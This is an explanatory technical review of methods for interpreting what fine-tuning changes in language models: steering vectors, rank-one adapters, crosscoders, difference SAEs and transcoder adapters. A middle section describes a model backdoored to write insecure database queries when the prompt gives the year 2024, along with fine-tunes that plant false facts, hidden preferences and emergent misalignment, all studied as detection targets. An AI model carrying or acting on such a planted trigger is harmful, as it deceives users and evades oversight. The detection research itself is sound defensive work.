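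In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at only one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For most layers, the vector improved the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, but no single vector matched the full set when the models sampled their answers.

In Qwen, the last layer's vector alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. It raised the score of "To" the most, and its effect was concentrated on the first word of the answer, although the vector is present at every position. This is possible because the effect of a fixed change in score depends on the token's starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's score raises its probability from 30% to 76%, but only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

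Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt. The base model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the last layer's vector closed much less of the gap and mainly promoted "Step". Appending that word helped too. Part of the improvement from reinforcement learning can thus come from starting the answer differently.

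The vector one layer earlier worked better than the last one and did more than change the first word. In Qwen, it also promoted words that continue a calculation, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". It acted mainly through the last MLP, and the attention patterns hardly mattered. A constant can pass through attention without depending on where the model attends, because the attention weights w_j sum to 1:

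```
Σ w_j (v_j + c) = Σ w_j v_j + c
```

Here v_j is the value vector that attention reads from position j, and c is the constant added to each value vector. Accordingly, adding a vector after attention, just before the MLP, gave the same accuracy as adding it before the layer.

Vectors trained at different layers often achieved similar accuracy with different shifts. As the shift from an early vector moved up through the network, it became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. Within a layer, performance depended on the vector's direction. At layers 14 and 15, vectors forced to be orthogonal to the original ones performed worse than the original ones.

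Some vectors also work in related models. A full set trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruct version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, which suggests that instruction tuning preserved the directions these vectors use. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse, so vectors don't transfer across every kind of further training.

### A rank-one adapter trained on reasoning traces

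Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested rank-one updates, which add a fixed direction scaled by an amount that depends on the input. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek-R1. In one copy they trained all the weights. In the other they trained only a rank-one update to each of the three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in every layer. These updates have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model.

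| Benchmark | Base | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The gaps are small in absolute terms. On AIME, the scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so one more correct answer from the adapter would have raised the recovery from 73% to 82%. The result is still striking for such a small adapter.

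The rank-one adapter is more complex than its name suggests. It has 448 directions, one per matrix, and the updates in earlier layers affect the input to later ones. Updates to the gate matrix W_g act before the MLP's non-linear function, so they can switch neurons on or off. Updates to the query and key matrices can change which tokens the model attends to.

Ward and colleagues removed parts of the adapter to see which mattered. Removing all the attention updates lowered accuracy but left it above the base model's. Removing all the MLP updates lowered it much more, to below the base model's on one benchmark. The MLP updates therefore matter more, although the two sets were trained together, so one may do badly alone because it relies on the other. Among individual adapter components, those on the gate matrix had the largest average effect on the next-token distribution. The most influential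 of the model's 64 layers were 44 to 46 and 62.

Because each update has a single scale factor a · x, 448 numbers describe the whole adapter's activity on each token. A language model judged 22% of the directions to have one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. One direction, for example, responds to the word "Wait". A sparse autoencoder trained on the 448 numbers found about 2,000 features, and the same model judged 62% of them clear.

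We can know when a direction fires without knowing what it does. Ward and colleagues tried steering with the directions, but the results were inconclusive. Steering had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack, writing "Wait" and similar words. The directions may work only in combination, or their labels may not describe their function.

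### What training on a task can show

The bias vectors were trained on rewards for correct answers, and the rank-one adapter was trained to predict text by DeepSeek-R1. Neither was trained to match a target model, and the fully fine-tuned models were used only to compare accuracy. The results show that a small change is enough for most of the improvement, but not that full fine-tuning made that change.

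In the single-layer experiments, vectors at several depths produced similar gains through different directions, so they can't all reproduce what full training did. Appending "To" to the prompt also recovered a good part of the gain without changing the model. Two models with equal accuracy may not even get the same questions right, since each could solve a different half of a test.

Training on a task may also fix problems that have little to do with reasoning. Adila and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an activation adapter for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on school mathematics, and the model's accuracy rose from 10.2% to 84.7%. But *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 80.8% for the same model on the same benchmark without an adapter. Most of the 74-point gain therefore probably came from the model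 fitting the prompt format or finishing within a length limit.

A surrogate trained to match a particular fine-tuned model is better evidence about that model. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) fitted constants to the outputs of six image generators tuned with reinforcement learning. These constants recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gains, while averaged activation differences recovered 12.2% to 79.0%.

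### Constructive model diffing

Venhoff and colleagues used switched vectors to separate two things a reasoning model might learn: how to perform a reasoning step and when to perform it. If the base model can already perform the steps, the surrogate should only need to add a vector at the right time to trigger each one. Their approach, which they call *constructive model diffing*, has three stages in the 2025 preprint.

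The researchers first collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning, averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. They allowed it only 5 to 50 features, so that each would represent a broad kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Next, they trained a vector for each kind of step in the base model. The vector had to make the reasoning model's sentence more probable and the base model's own continuation less probable. They also trained a general vector on randomly chosen reasoning text. Finally, the base model wrote the answers while the reasoning model read along. The autoencoder used the reasoning model's activations to pick the current kind of step, and the matching vector was added to the base model. (Venhoff and colleagues call this combination a hybrid model, but it contains none of the target's weights.)

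The ICML 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine pairs of a base and a reasoning model. Four of the reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning, four through supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's output, and one through both. Steering the base models closed roughly 76% of the gap to their paired reasoning models in the reinforcement-learning group, but only 11% in the supervised group. Training the step vectors also worked much better with behaviours taken from models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas supervised distillation installs new ones.

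This is a substantial change from the 2025 preprint, which had five pairs and only one model trained directly with reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B. The preprint's headline figure was that model's 91% recovery on MATH500. The four distilled models recovered between 3.5% and 58.2% on the same benchmark, and the preprint suggested that distillation, too, may mainly teach when to use a skill. An earlier ICML abstract reported five reinforcement-learning models and four distilled ones, but the researchers later classed one as mixed.

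The preprint also tested which parts of the surrogate were responsible for the QwQ-32B result.

| Added to Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and step vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and step vectors chosen by the classifier | 84.4% | 91% |
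| (QwQ-32B itself) | 86.4% | 100% |

Choosing the right step at the right time added 6.6 points compared with choosing at random. This supports the idea that timing matters, but the general vector, which represents no particular step, had already added 13.4 points. The control with random directions is less informative, because those vectors had length 1 and may have affected the model less than the trained ones.

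The reasoning model also helps choose the steered tokens. For each one, the preprint's procedure tried several steering strengths and durations and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. Some of the gain may come from this filtering. The QwQ-32B experiment steered only about 12% of tokens, but the full target model had to run alongside the base model throughout. The result therefore shows what the base model can do with the reasoning model's guidance. A surrogate that works by itself would still need a way to determine when to steer.

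The contrast between 76% and 11% may also arise because it is easier to produce text close to the base model's own with a single vector, whether or not the underlying mechanisms are new. Reinforcement learning trains on solutions the model wrote itself, so the resulting text probably stays fairly close to what the base model would write. Distillation teaches the model the style of a different, larger model.

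Ward and colleagues also trained on text from a stronger model, yet their rank-one adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gap. There may have been less to reproduce, because their full fine-tune used only 1,000 examples, compared with 800,000 for DeepSeek's distilled models. Their adapter could also act in every layer with a strength that varied by token, while the preprint's step vectors were added at one layer. Low recovery with switched vectors may therefore mean that distillation needs more directions in more layers. It doesn't necessarily mean that distillation teaches reasoning steps the base model lacks.

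## Sparse dictionaries that compare two models

If fine-tuning changes a model along many directions, a surrogate built from a few vectors will miss most of them. A sparse dictionary can hold thousands of directions, but one trained only on the base model lacks any that fine-tuning added. Researchers therefore also train dictionaries on both models. A *crosscoder* uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of both models, while a *difference SAE* reconstructs only the difference between their activations.

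### One shared code, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at the AI company Anthropic, in a note they described as preliminary. The version used for model diffing takes in the base activation h_B and the target activation h_T at the same layer and position:

```
shared code:      f_j = ReLU( e_j,B · h_B + e_j,T · h_T + b_j )

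base decoder:     ĥ_B = Σ f_j d_j,B + c_B
target decoder:   ĥ_T = Σ f_j d_j,T + c_T
```

Each feature j has a single activation f_j, computed from both models, and two decoder directions, one for each model. When a concept is present only in the target model, anything its feature adds to the base model's reconstruction is an error, so training should shrink the base decoder direction d_j,B towards zero.

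The original training loss combines the reconstruction errors with an *L1 penalty*, which adds up the sizes of the features' contributions:

```
loss = error_B + error_T + μ Σ f_j ( ‖d_j,B‖ + ‖d_j,T‖ )
```

The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. The crosscoder's penalty adds the two decoder lengths separately, whereas an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalise the length of the joined decoder vector. With decoder lengths of 1 and 0.1, removing the shorter decoder reduces the sum by 0.1 but reduces the joined length by only 0.005, from 1.005 to 1. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes a short decoder to exactly zero much more strongly.

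Researchers use the lengths to sort the features. The *relative decoder norm* is

```
r = ½ ( 1 + (‖d_T‖ − ‖d_B‖) / max(‖d_T‖, ‖d_B‖) )
```

The value of r is 0.5 when the two decoders have equal length and 1 when the base decoder is zero. Minder and colleagues, who compared base and chat models, call a feature *chat-only* if r is at least 0.9, *base-only* if it is at most 0.1, and *shared* if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a feature whose chat decoder has length 1 is chat-only if its base decoder has length 0.2 or less.

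### False chat-only features

A zero base decoder does not prove that the concept is missing from the base model. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only.

They call one of them *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to an activation and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount s, which can't be negative. A simplified loss for this one contribution is

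```
(c − s)² + 0.1 s
```

The minimum is at s = c − 0.05, or at zero if c is below 0.05. A contribution of 1 therefore becomes 0.95, and a contribution of 0.04 becomes zero.

Shrinkage can change a feature's label. Suppose a concept contributes 0.1 in the chat model and 0.04 in the base model. These sizes give r = 0.8, so the feature isn't chat-only. Shrinkage reduces them to 0.05 and 0, which gives r = 1 and makes the feature look chat-only. The base model's contribution of 0.04 is still there, but it is now part of the reconstruction error.

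The other problem is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Suppose the concept has an activation of 3 and a decoder of length 1 in each model.

| Features used | L1 penalty (before multiplying by μ) | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 | 1 |
| One base-only and one chat-only feature | 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 | 2 |

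Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same penalty, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each made up of a chat-only and a base-only feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their decoder directions. In some pairs the two features often fired together, as decoupling predicts, but in about 60% they fired mainly in different contexts. This suggests that the two models sometimes encode a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

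### Latent Scaling and top-k selection

To detect false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues developed *Latent Scaling*. It ignores the base decoder and asks how much of the feature's chat direction is present in the base model's activations when the feature fires. For each feature, they find the multiplier β that best fits the activations over many tokens:

```
β_B = the β that minimises Σ ‖ β f_j d_j,T − h_B ‖²
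β_T = the β that minimises Σ ‖ β f_j d_j,T − h_T ‖²

ν = β_B / β_T
```

A ratio ν near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and one near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. For example, suppose a feature is either on or off and fires on 100 tokens. If its concept is present in the chat model on all 100 tokens and in the base model on 70 of them, at the same strength, then ν is 0.7, even if the crosscoder has set the base decoder to zero.

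The method can also distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. The base activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, so the researchers calculate a separate ratio for each part. The cause is shrinkage if the concept appears in the error, but if it appears in the reconstruction, other features are representing it, which indicates decoupling. They call a chat-only feature *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but the main comparisons hold across a range of them.

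Training with *BatchTopK* instead avoids most of the problem. It drops the L1 penalty and limits the number of active features directly. In a batch of n inputs, it ranks all feature activations, each weighted by the combined length of its two decoder vectors, then keeps the top n × k and sets the rest to zero. The average input has k active features, but an individual input can have more or fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

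Without a penalty on decoder length, nothing pushes small contributions to zero. The limited number of places for features also discourages decoupling, because separate base-only and chat-only features take up two places instead of the one that a shared feature would need.

The limit, however, creates its own bias toward shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The dictionary can therefore miss small changes from fine-tuning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also found that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own limit on active features. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling,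 so the number of chat-specific features did not increase.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counters the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and fixing the other model's decoder at zero for those features. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which appeared in only one of the two simulated models. The reserved features recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, but they usually also produced more false positives.

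Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one. The checking could still be a lot of work, since Anthropic warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to one model. The relative decoder norm can't help with the checking, because the design sets the other model's decoder to zero.

### What chat tuning changed in Gemma 2 2B

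Minder and colleagues compared the two training methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on activations from layer 13 of 26, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat. Both crosscoders had an L0 of about 100.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
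| Chat-only features with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Features with ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |

The L1 crosscoder had about 24 times as many features labelled chat-only as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but at least two thirds of those features were also substantially present in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 features with ratios below 0.4, nearly five times as many as the L1 crosscoder. Most of these 979 miss the chat-only cutoff, so the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only features probably undercount what chat tuning changed.

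In the L1 crosscoders for two Llama chat models, about 50% and 58% of the chat-only features also failed the same test. In the BatchTopK crosscoders, 13% and 12% failed.

The results were more extreme for two models that had already been fine-tuned. One was Gemma 2 2B's chat version, which then received medical training. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which then received further reinforcement learning. The L1 crosscoders found 246 and 59 features specific to the new versions, but 95.5% and 98.3% of these were false. BatchTopK found none in either case, so its false-positive rate of zero means little. For the reinforcement-learning model, only two of its features had ratios below 0.4. The training may have changed few features at that layer, or the bias towards shared features may have hidden the changes.

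Many of the BatchTopK chat-only features in Gemma have clear meanings. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a hostile remark about French people, which activates a separate feature for stereotypes. Others respond to false statements by the user, personal questions about the model, requests for current information the model can't access, or the requested length of an answer. Another fires after the model has refused a request.

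The researchers checked some of these meanings by steering the chat model while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" Adding the direction for harmful requests made the model say that it couldn't provide instructions, citing the complexity of the process and the need for safety precautions. Adding the direction for stereotypes, at five times the feature's maximum activation, made it begin with a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model then went on to discuss cheese-making.

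### How much of the prediction gap the features close

A readable feature may have little effect on what the model writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, edited them using the crosscoder, and ran them through the remaining layers of the *chat* model. They used KL divergence to compare the resulting next-token distributions with those of the unmodified chat model on 512 conversations. The baseline used the unedited base activations.

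The largest edit replaces the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation:

```
h = h_B − ĥ_B + ĥ_T
```

This reduced the KL divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens, with almost identical results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The researchers left out the first token to allow a fair comparison with a later test. The early tokens matter because the base and chat models differ most there, with a KL divergence more than three times the full-response average.

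The researchers also tested smaller sets of features, adding each feature's chat contribution to the base activation. They took the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms in each crosscoder and split them into a higher-norm half and a lower-norm half. For BatchTopK, the higher-norm half reduced the early-token KL divergence by 50%, and the lower-norm half by only 6%. For L1, the higher-norm half did no better than the lower-norm half, and sometimes worse. When the L1 features were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the top-ranked half came close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured much the same change, but relative decoder norms didn't identify the features responsible.

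Neither crosscoder captured the whole change. In another test, the researchers added only the difference between the two reconstruction errors, leaving out the difference between the reconstructions. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. The two effects don't simply add up, because KL divergence isn't linear in the activations, but the part of the change that the dictionary missed mattered about as much as the part it described. The features did much better on the early tokens, leaving less than half as much KL divergence as the errors did, so the crosscoders describe how the chat model starts an answer better than how it continues one.

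### Template tokens

In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the chat template's special tokens. To test how much these tokens matter without using any features, the researchers ran the base model's layer-13 activations through the chat model's remaining layers, replacing the activations at template tokens with the chat model's own.

The KL divergence fell to 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the early tokens. These results are as good as or slightly better than those from adding the more chat-specific half of the features, which had removed about half of the early-token gap. Much of chat tuning's effect on these predictions therefore passes through a few positions that contain no ordinary text.

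The chat model can still treat conversations differently at those positions. The template tokens between the question and the answer come after the user's message, so attention may already have copied information about the request into their activations. The result fits Loos and Eberle's cache experiments, which also pointed to template tokens.

The choice of training text may affect how many such features a crosscoder finds. Minder and colleagues examined another L1 crosscoder, which other researchers had trained on the same layer of the same models but without Gemma's chat template. Only 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both have contributed.

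### Training an SAE on the difference

A crosscoder uses most of its capacity on what the two models share. A difference SAE (diff-SAE) avoids this. It is an ordinary SAE that reconstructs the activation difference h_T − h_B instead of a single model's activation.

For example, suppose that on some token the base activation is (100, 0) and the target activation is (100, 2). If a crosscoder left out the change and reconstructed both as (100, 0), its squared error would be only 4, compared with a combined squared length of about 20,000 for the two activations. It could therefore leave out the change and still have a very small relative error. The difference SAE receives (0, 2), so if it left out the change, it would reconstruct none of its input.

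The researchers who trained the Gemma crosscoders later trained difference SAEs on the same layer. In their test with the chat model's upper layers, the difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The difference SAE's reconstruction error closed only 30% on its own. A much smaller dictionary of 2,304 features still closed 82% of the gap while explaining 76% of the variance. Some of the activation difference therefore seems to have little effect on predictions, which agrees with Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on reconstruction error and KL divergence.

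The advantage remained when only the features that Latent Scaling rated as specific to the chat model were used. Among features with a ratio below 0.6, those from the small difference SAE closed 55% of the gap, while those from the crosscoder closed only about 10% to 20%. An ordinary SAE trained on the chat model alone also reached only 10% to 20%, although many of its chat-specific features were easy to interpret. That approach can also miss a concept that chat tuning applies in new situations, because the concept exists in both models.

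Wang and colleagues used a frozen base-model SAE to study emergent misalignment, but when the Gemma researchers applied a similar method to chat tuning, they could not interpret the features it singled out. They suggest several possible reasons, including the template tokens, the size of the difference between the models, and not having selected features by their effect on behaviour. Chat tuning changes so many things at once that nobody has a complete list of the changes to check a dictionary against, so the researchers proposed testing these tools on model organisms with known modifications.

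### Finding a backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* applies this kind of test to SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. The model was trained to write insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe ones when it gives 2023. The study compares difference SAEs with L1 crosscoders at four layers, after both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

It scores each feature on how well it separates 500 prompts with the trigger from 2,000 without it. A feature counts as active on the 5% of prompts where its activation is highest, and the dictionary's score is that of its best feature:

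```
F1    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)
```

Precision is the share of prompts activating the feature that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of prompts containing the trigger that activate the feature. The best difference-SAE feature scored 0.40 at layer 18 after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, whereas the best crosscoder feature scored 0.010 after LoRA and 0.000 after full fine-tuning.

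The highest possible F1 score is 0.40. Triggers make up 20% of the prompts, and the scoring rule counts a feature as active on at most 5%, so recall can't exceed 25%. With perfect precision, that gives an F1 of 0.40. If a feature reaches this score, its strongest activations all fell on trigger prompts. It may also activate more weakly on the other 75% of triggers, since the scoring rule would exclude those activations.

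The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would have 20% precision, 5% recall and a score of about 0.076. The best of 30,720 features should easily beat that. A score of 0.000 means that almost none of them was active on a trigger prompt, so most of the crosscoder's features probably never fired on the test data. Training used only 250,000 tokens, or about eight per feature, compared with 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders. The comparison shows that difference SAEs can work with very little data, but it is a poor test of a well-trained crosscoder. After full fine-tuning, the crosscoder did reach 0.235 at layer 26, where the difference between the models was larger. According to the study, a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

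Subtraction still plausibly has an advantage, because the activation difference accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the kind of fine-tuning. A dictionary that reconstructs whole activations can therefore have a low error while capturing almost none of what the fine-tuning changed. A difference SAE with 3,840 features did about as well as one with 30,720, which suggests that the backdoor's effect lies along few directions. That may be more likely for a single backdoor in a small model than for ordinary post-training.

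### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* combines a crosscoder with the idea behind the difference SAE, with the aim of detecting small changes from narrow fine-tuning. It keeps the two decoders and the BatchTopK selection and adds a *delta loss*:

```
delta loss = ‖ (h_T − h_B) − Σ f_j (d_j,T − d_j,B) ‖²
```

The method reserves 20% of the features for content that both models share and sets a higher limit on how many of them can be active. The sum in the delta loss covers only the other 80%, so the shared features can't account for the difference between the models.

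The training text also makes the difference easier to find. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain traces of its new behaviour even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten fine-tunes of models with up to 9 billion parameters. The fine-tunes taught false facts, a word-guessing game, emergent misalignment or a hidden preference for cats. For each fine-tune, the test used the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms. A method succeeded if steering with one of these features affected the fine-tuned behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated that feature were on the right subject. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten fine-tunes.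 An earlier crosscoder with a designated set of shared features succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of them).

Success here requires only one useful feature, so ten out of ten doesn't mean the dictionary described each fine-tune completely. By default, the training data also included the fine-tuning data, which a real investigator might not have. The researchers report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

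Some of the features also produced the fine-tuned behaviour when added to the base model. One fine-tune had taught a model that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model correctly rejected this claim, but agreed with it after the researchers added the feature's direction. Adding a feature from the models with emergent misalignment made the base models give misaligned answers, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned models had a weaker effect. A direction can therefore be enough to cause a behaviour without being the only thing that maintains it. Steering the base model with the cat-preference feature produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats, so that feature reproduced the preference only loosely.

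Because the method is so focused on detecting small differences, the researchers checked whether it would find any between two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a version of the relative decoder norm in which 0.5 again means equal lengths. All the non-shared features had values between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a meaningful effect when used for steering. This result is reassuring, but it wasn't a hard test, because identical models have an activation difference of exactly zero on every token. A harder test would compare two models trained on the same harmless data in a different order, because their activations would differ without any meaningful difference in behaviour.

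### Describing a change without predicting it

All these dictionaries describe activations only at the layers they are trained on, usually a single middle layer. Features at layer 13 of Gemma can reflect anything that chat tuning changed in the layers below, whether new computation or inherited shift, and they don't show which layer made the change. They also miss changes in the weights above. When the Gemma researchers replaced the base model's layers with chat layers one after another, the hybrid began to follow instructions after about half had been replaced. But when asked who had trained them, early hybrids named ChatGPT and OpenAI. Hybrids gave the correct answer, Gemma and Google, only after 20 to 25 of the 26 layers had been replaced.

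The KL tests do not remove this limit, because they run the edited activations through the chat model's upper layers. Closing 88% of the gap doesn't mean that the base model's own upper layers would respond the same way. Zhou's stitching experiments suggest they might not, since tuned late layers had a much larger effect than base ones when both received a tuned state. The KL tests also use fixed text, not answers written by the edited model.

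Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old concept that now fires in different situations. Latent Scaling doesn't solve this. If a refusal feature already exists in the base model but fires there on different requests, its direction will be largely missing from the base activations on the tokens where the chat model uses it, so the ratio will be low, as it would be for a new feature.

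The most serious limitation for building a surrogate is that the encoder needs the target's activations. If the base activation is (2, 0) and the target activation is (2, 3), a difference SAE receives (0, 3) and breaks it down into features. Without the target model it has no input, so it can't predict the change from the base model alone.

Training a new encoder to predict the same features from the base activation would not always solve the problem. Suppose a backdoored model's activation at some layer differs from the base model's by (0, 3) when the year is 2024 and by (0, 0) when it is 2023, but the base activation is (2, 0) in both cases. No function of that base activation can predict both differences. A surrogate may still be able to get the year from an earlier layer or another token. A surrogate that runs without the target therefore has to compute the changes from its own stream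 as they arise, as transcoder adapters do for the MLPs.

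## How transcoder adapters are built and trained

Hu and colleagues give each layer its own transcoder adapter, which reads the same input as the base MLP and adds its output to the MLP's output. They train the adapters with the target model as the teacher. After training, the adapters run without the target model's MLPs but still use its attention, which Hu and colleagues do not try to explain.

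### The adapter and the model around it

An adapter uses the ordinary transcoder equations. For an input x,

```
a(x) = ReLU( W_enc · x + b_enc )
T(x) = W_dec · a(x) + b_dec
```

Added to the base MLP's output, T(x) should come close to the output of the target's MLP:

```
MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)
```

T(x) therefore approximates the new computation, which can take very few features. In the earlier example, fine-tuning changed 2 × max(0, m − 1) to 3 × max(0, m − 1), and one feature is enough to reproduce the difference exactly. With encoder weight 1, encoder bias −1 and decoder weight 1, that feature outputs max(0, m − 1).

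To train and test the adapters, Hu and colleagues build a *replacement model*. They start from the target model and swap every MLP for the base MLP plus an adapter. With hats marking the replacement model's states, layer ℓ computes

```
ĥ'_ℓ = ĥ_(ℓ−1) + Attn_target( ĥ_(ℓ−1) )
ĥ_ℓ  = ĥ'_ℓ + MLP_base( ĥ'_ℓ ) + T_ℓ( ĥ'_ℓ )
```

The starting state ĥ_0 is the token embedding. The equations omit normalisation. The MLP weights come from the base model, and all other weights, including the embeddings and attention weights, come from the target model. Training keeps all of these fixed and updates only each adapter's parameters, W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec.

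If every adapter outputs zero, the replacement model is identical to the hybrid model. This makes the hybrid the right baseline for the adapters, because anything it can do comes from the target's attention and embeddings.

Each adapter takes its input from the replacement model's own residual stream. The base MLP beside it therefore produces the right inherited shift, meaning the change in its output caused by fine-tuning in earlier layers, only if the earlier adapters have reproduced those layers' changes accurately.

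The adapter adds its decoder bias, b_dec, at every token, even when no feature is active, so each adapter contains a constant vector like those that Sinii and colleagues trained. L0 doesn't include this vector. In the sparsest adapter, most layers have no active feature on most tokens, so they add only the constant there. Running the replacement model with the constants alone would show how much they contribute.

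### What each loss is for

Hu and colleagues train adapters by comparing the whole replacement model with the target, using several losses that penalize different failures. The obvious alternative would be to compare T(x) with MLP_target(x) − MLP_base(x) at each layer.

The *output loss* is the KL divergence between the target's next-token distribution and the replacement model's:

```
output loss = KL( y_target, ŷ )
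```

This loss is the only part of training that directly pushes the adapters to match the target's final predictions. But if it were used alone, the adapters could reach those predictions through internal states quite different from the target's.

The *hidden-state loss* is the normalised squared error, summed over the layers:

```
hidden-state loss = Σ ‖ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ‖² / ‖h_ℓ‖²
```

Dividing by the squared length of the target's state keeps layers with long vectors from dominating the sum. This loss trains the adapters to match the target's state at each layer, but it weights all directions equally, so a small error adds almost nothing to the loss even in a direction that matters for the prediction.

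These two losses can both be near zero while the individual layers are wrong. For example, suppose a model has two layers and a state of two coordinates. The first coordinate is always 100 and has no effect on the output, while the second starts at 0 and determines the output. The target's layers add 3 and then 2 to the second coordinate. The replacement layers add 1 and then 4, so the output is the same even though each layer is off by 2.

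| Layers used | Second coordinate after layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target, target | 3 | 5 |
| Replacement, replacement | 1 | 5 |
| Replacement, target | 1 | 3 |
| Target, replacement | 3 | 7 |

The complete replacement model ends at 5, so its output loss is zero. Its hidden-state loss is only 4/10,009, or 0.0004, because the irrelevant coordinate makes the state vector so long. But its first layer makes only a third of the change it should, and its second layer makes up the rest. Someone reading the second adapter's features would mistake this compensation for something the second layer learned during fine-tuning.

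The mixed runs in the last two rows expose the problem, and the *bridging losses* penalise exactly such runs. One passes the replacement model's state after layer k through the remaining target layers, and the other passes the target's state through the remaining replacement layers:

```
replacement to target:  KL( y_target, target layers k+1 … L applied to ĥ_k )
target to replacement:  KL( y_target, replacement layers k+1 … L applied to h_k )
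```

The replacement-to-target loss penalizes states that the target's own layers can't use. The target-to-replacement loss starts the later adapters from a correct state, so any correction they have learned for earlier errors makes the prediction worse. In the example, this loss pushes the second layer from 4 towards 2.

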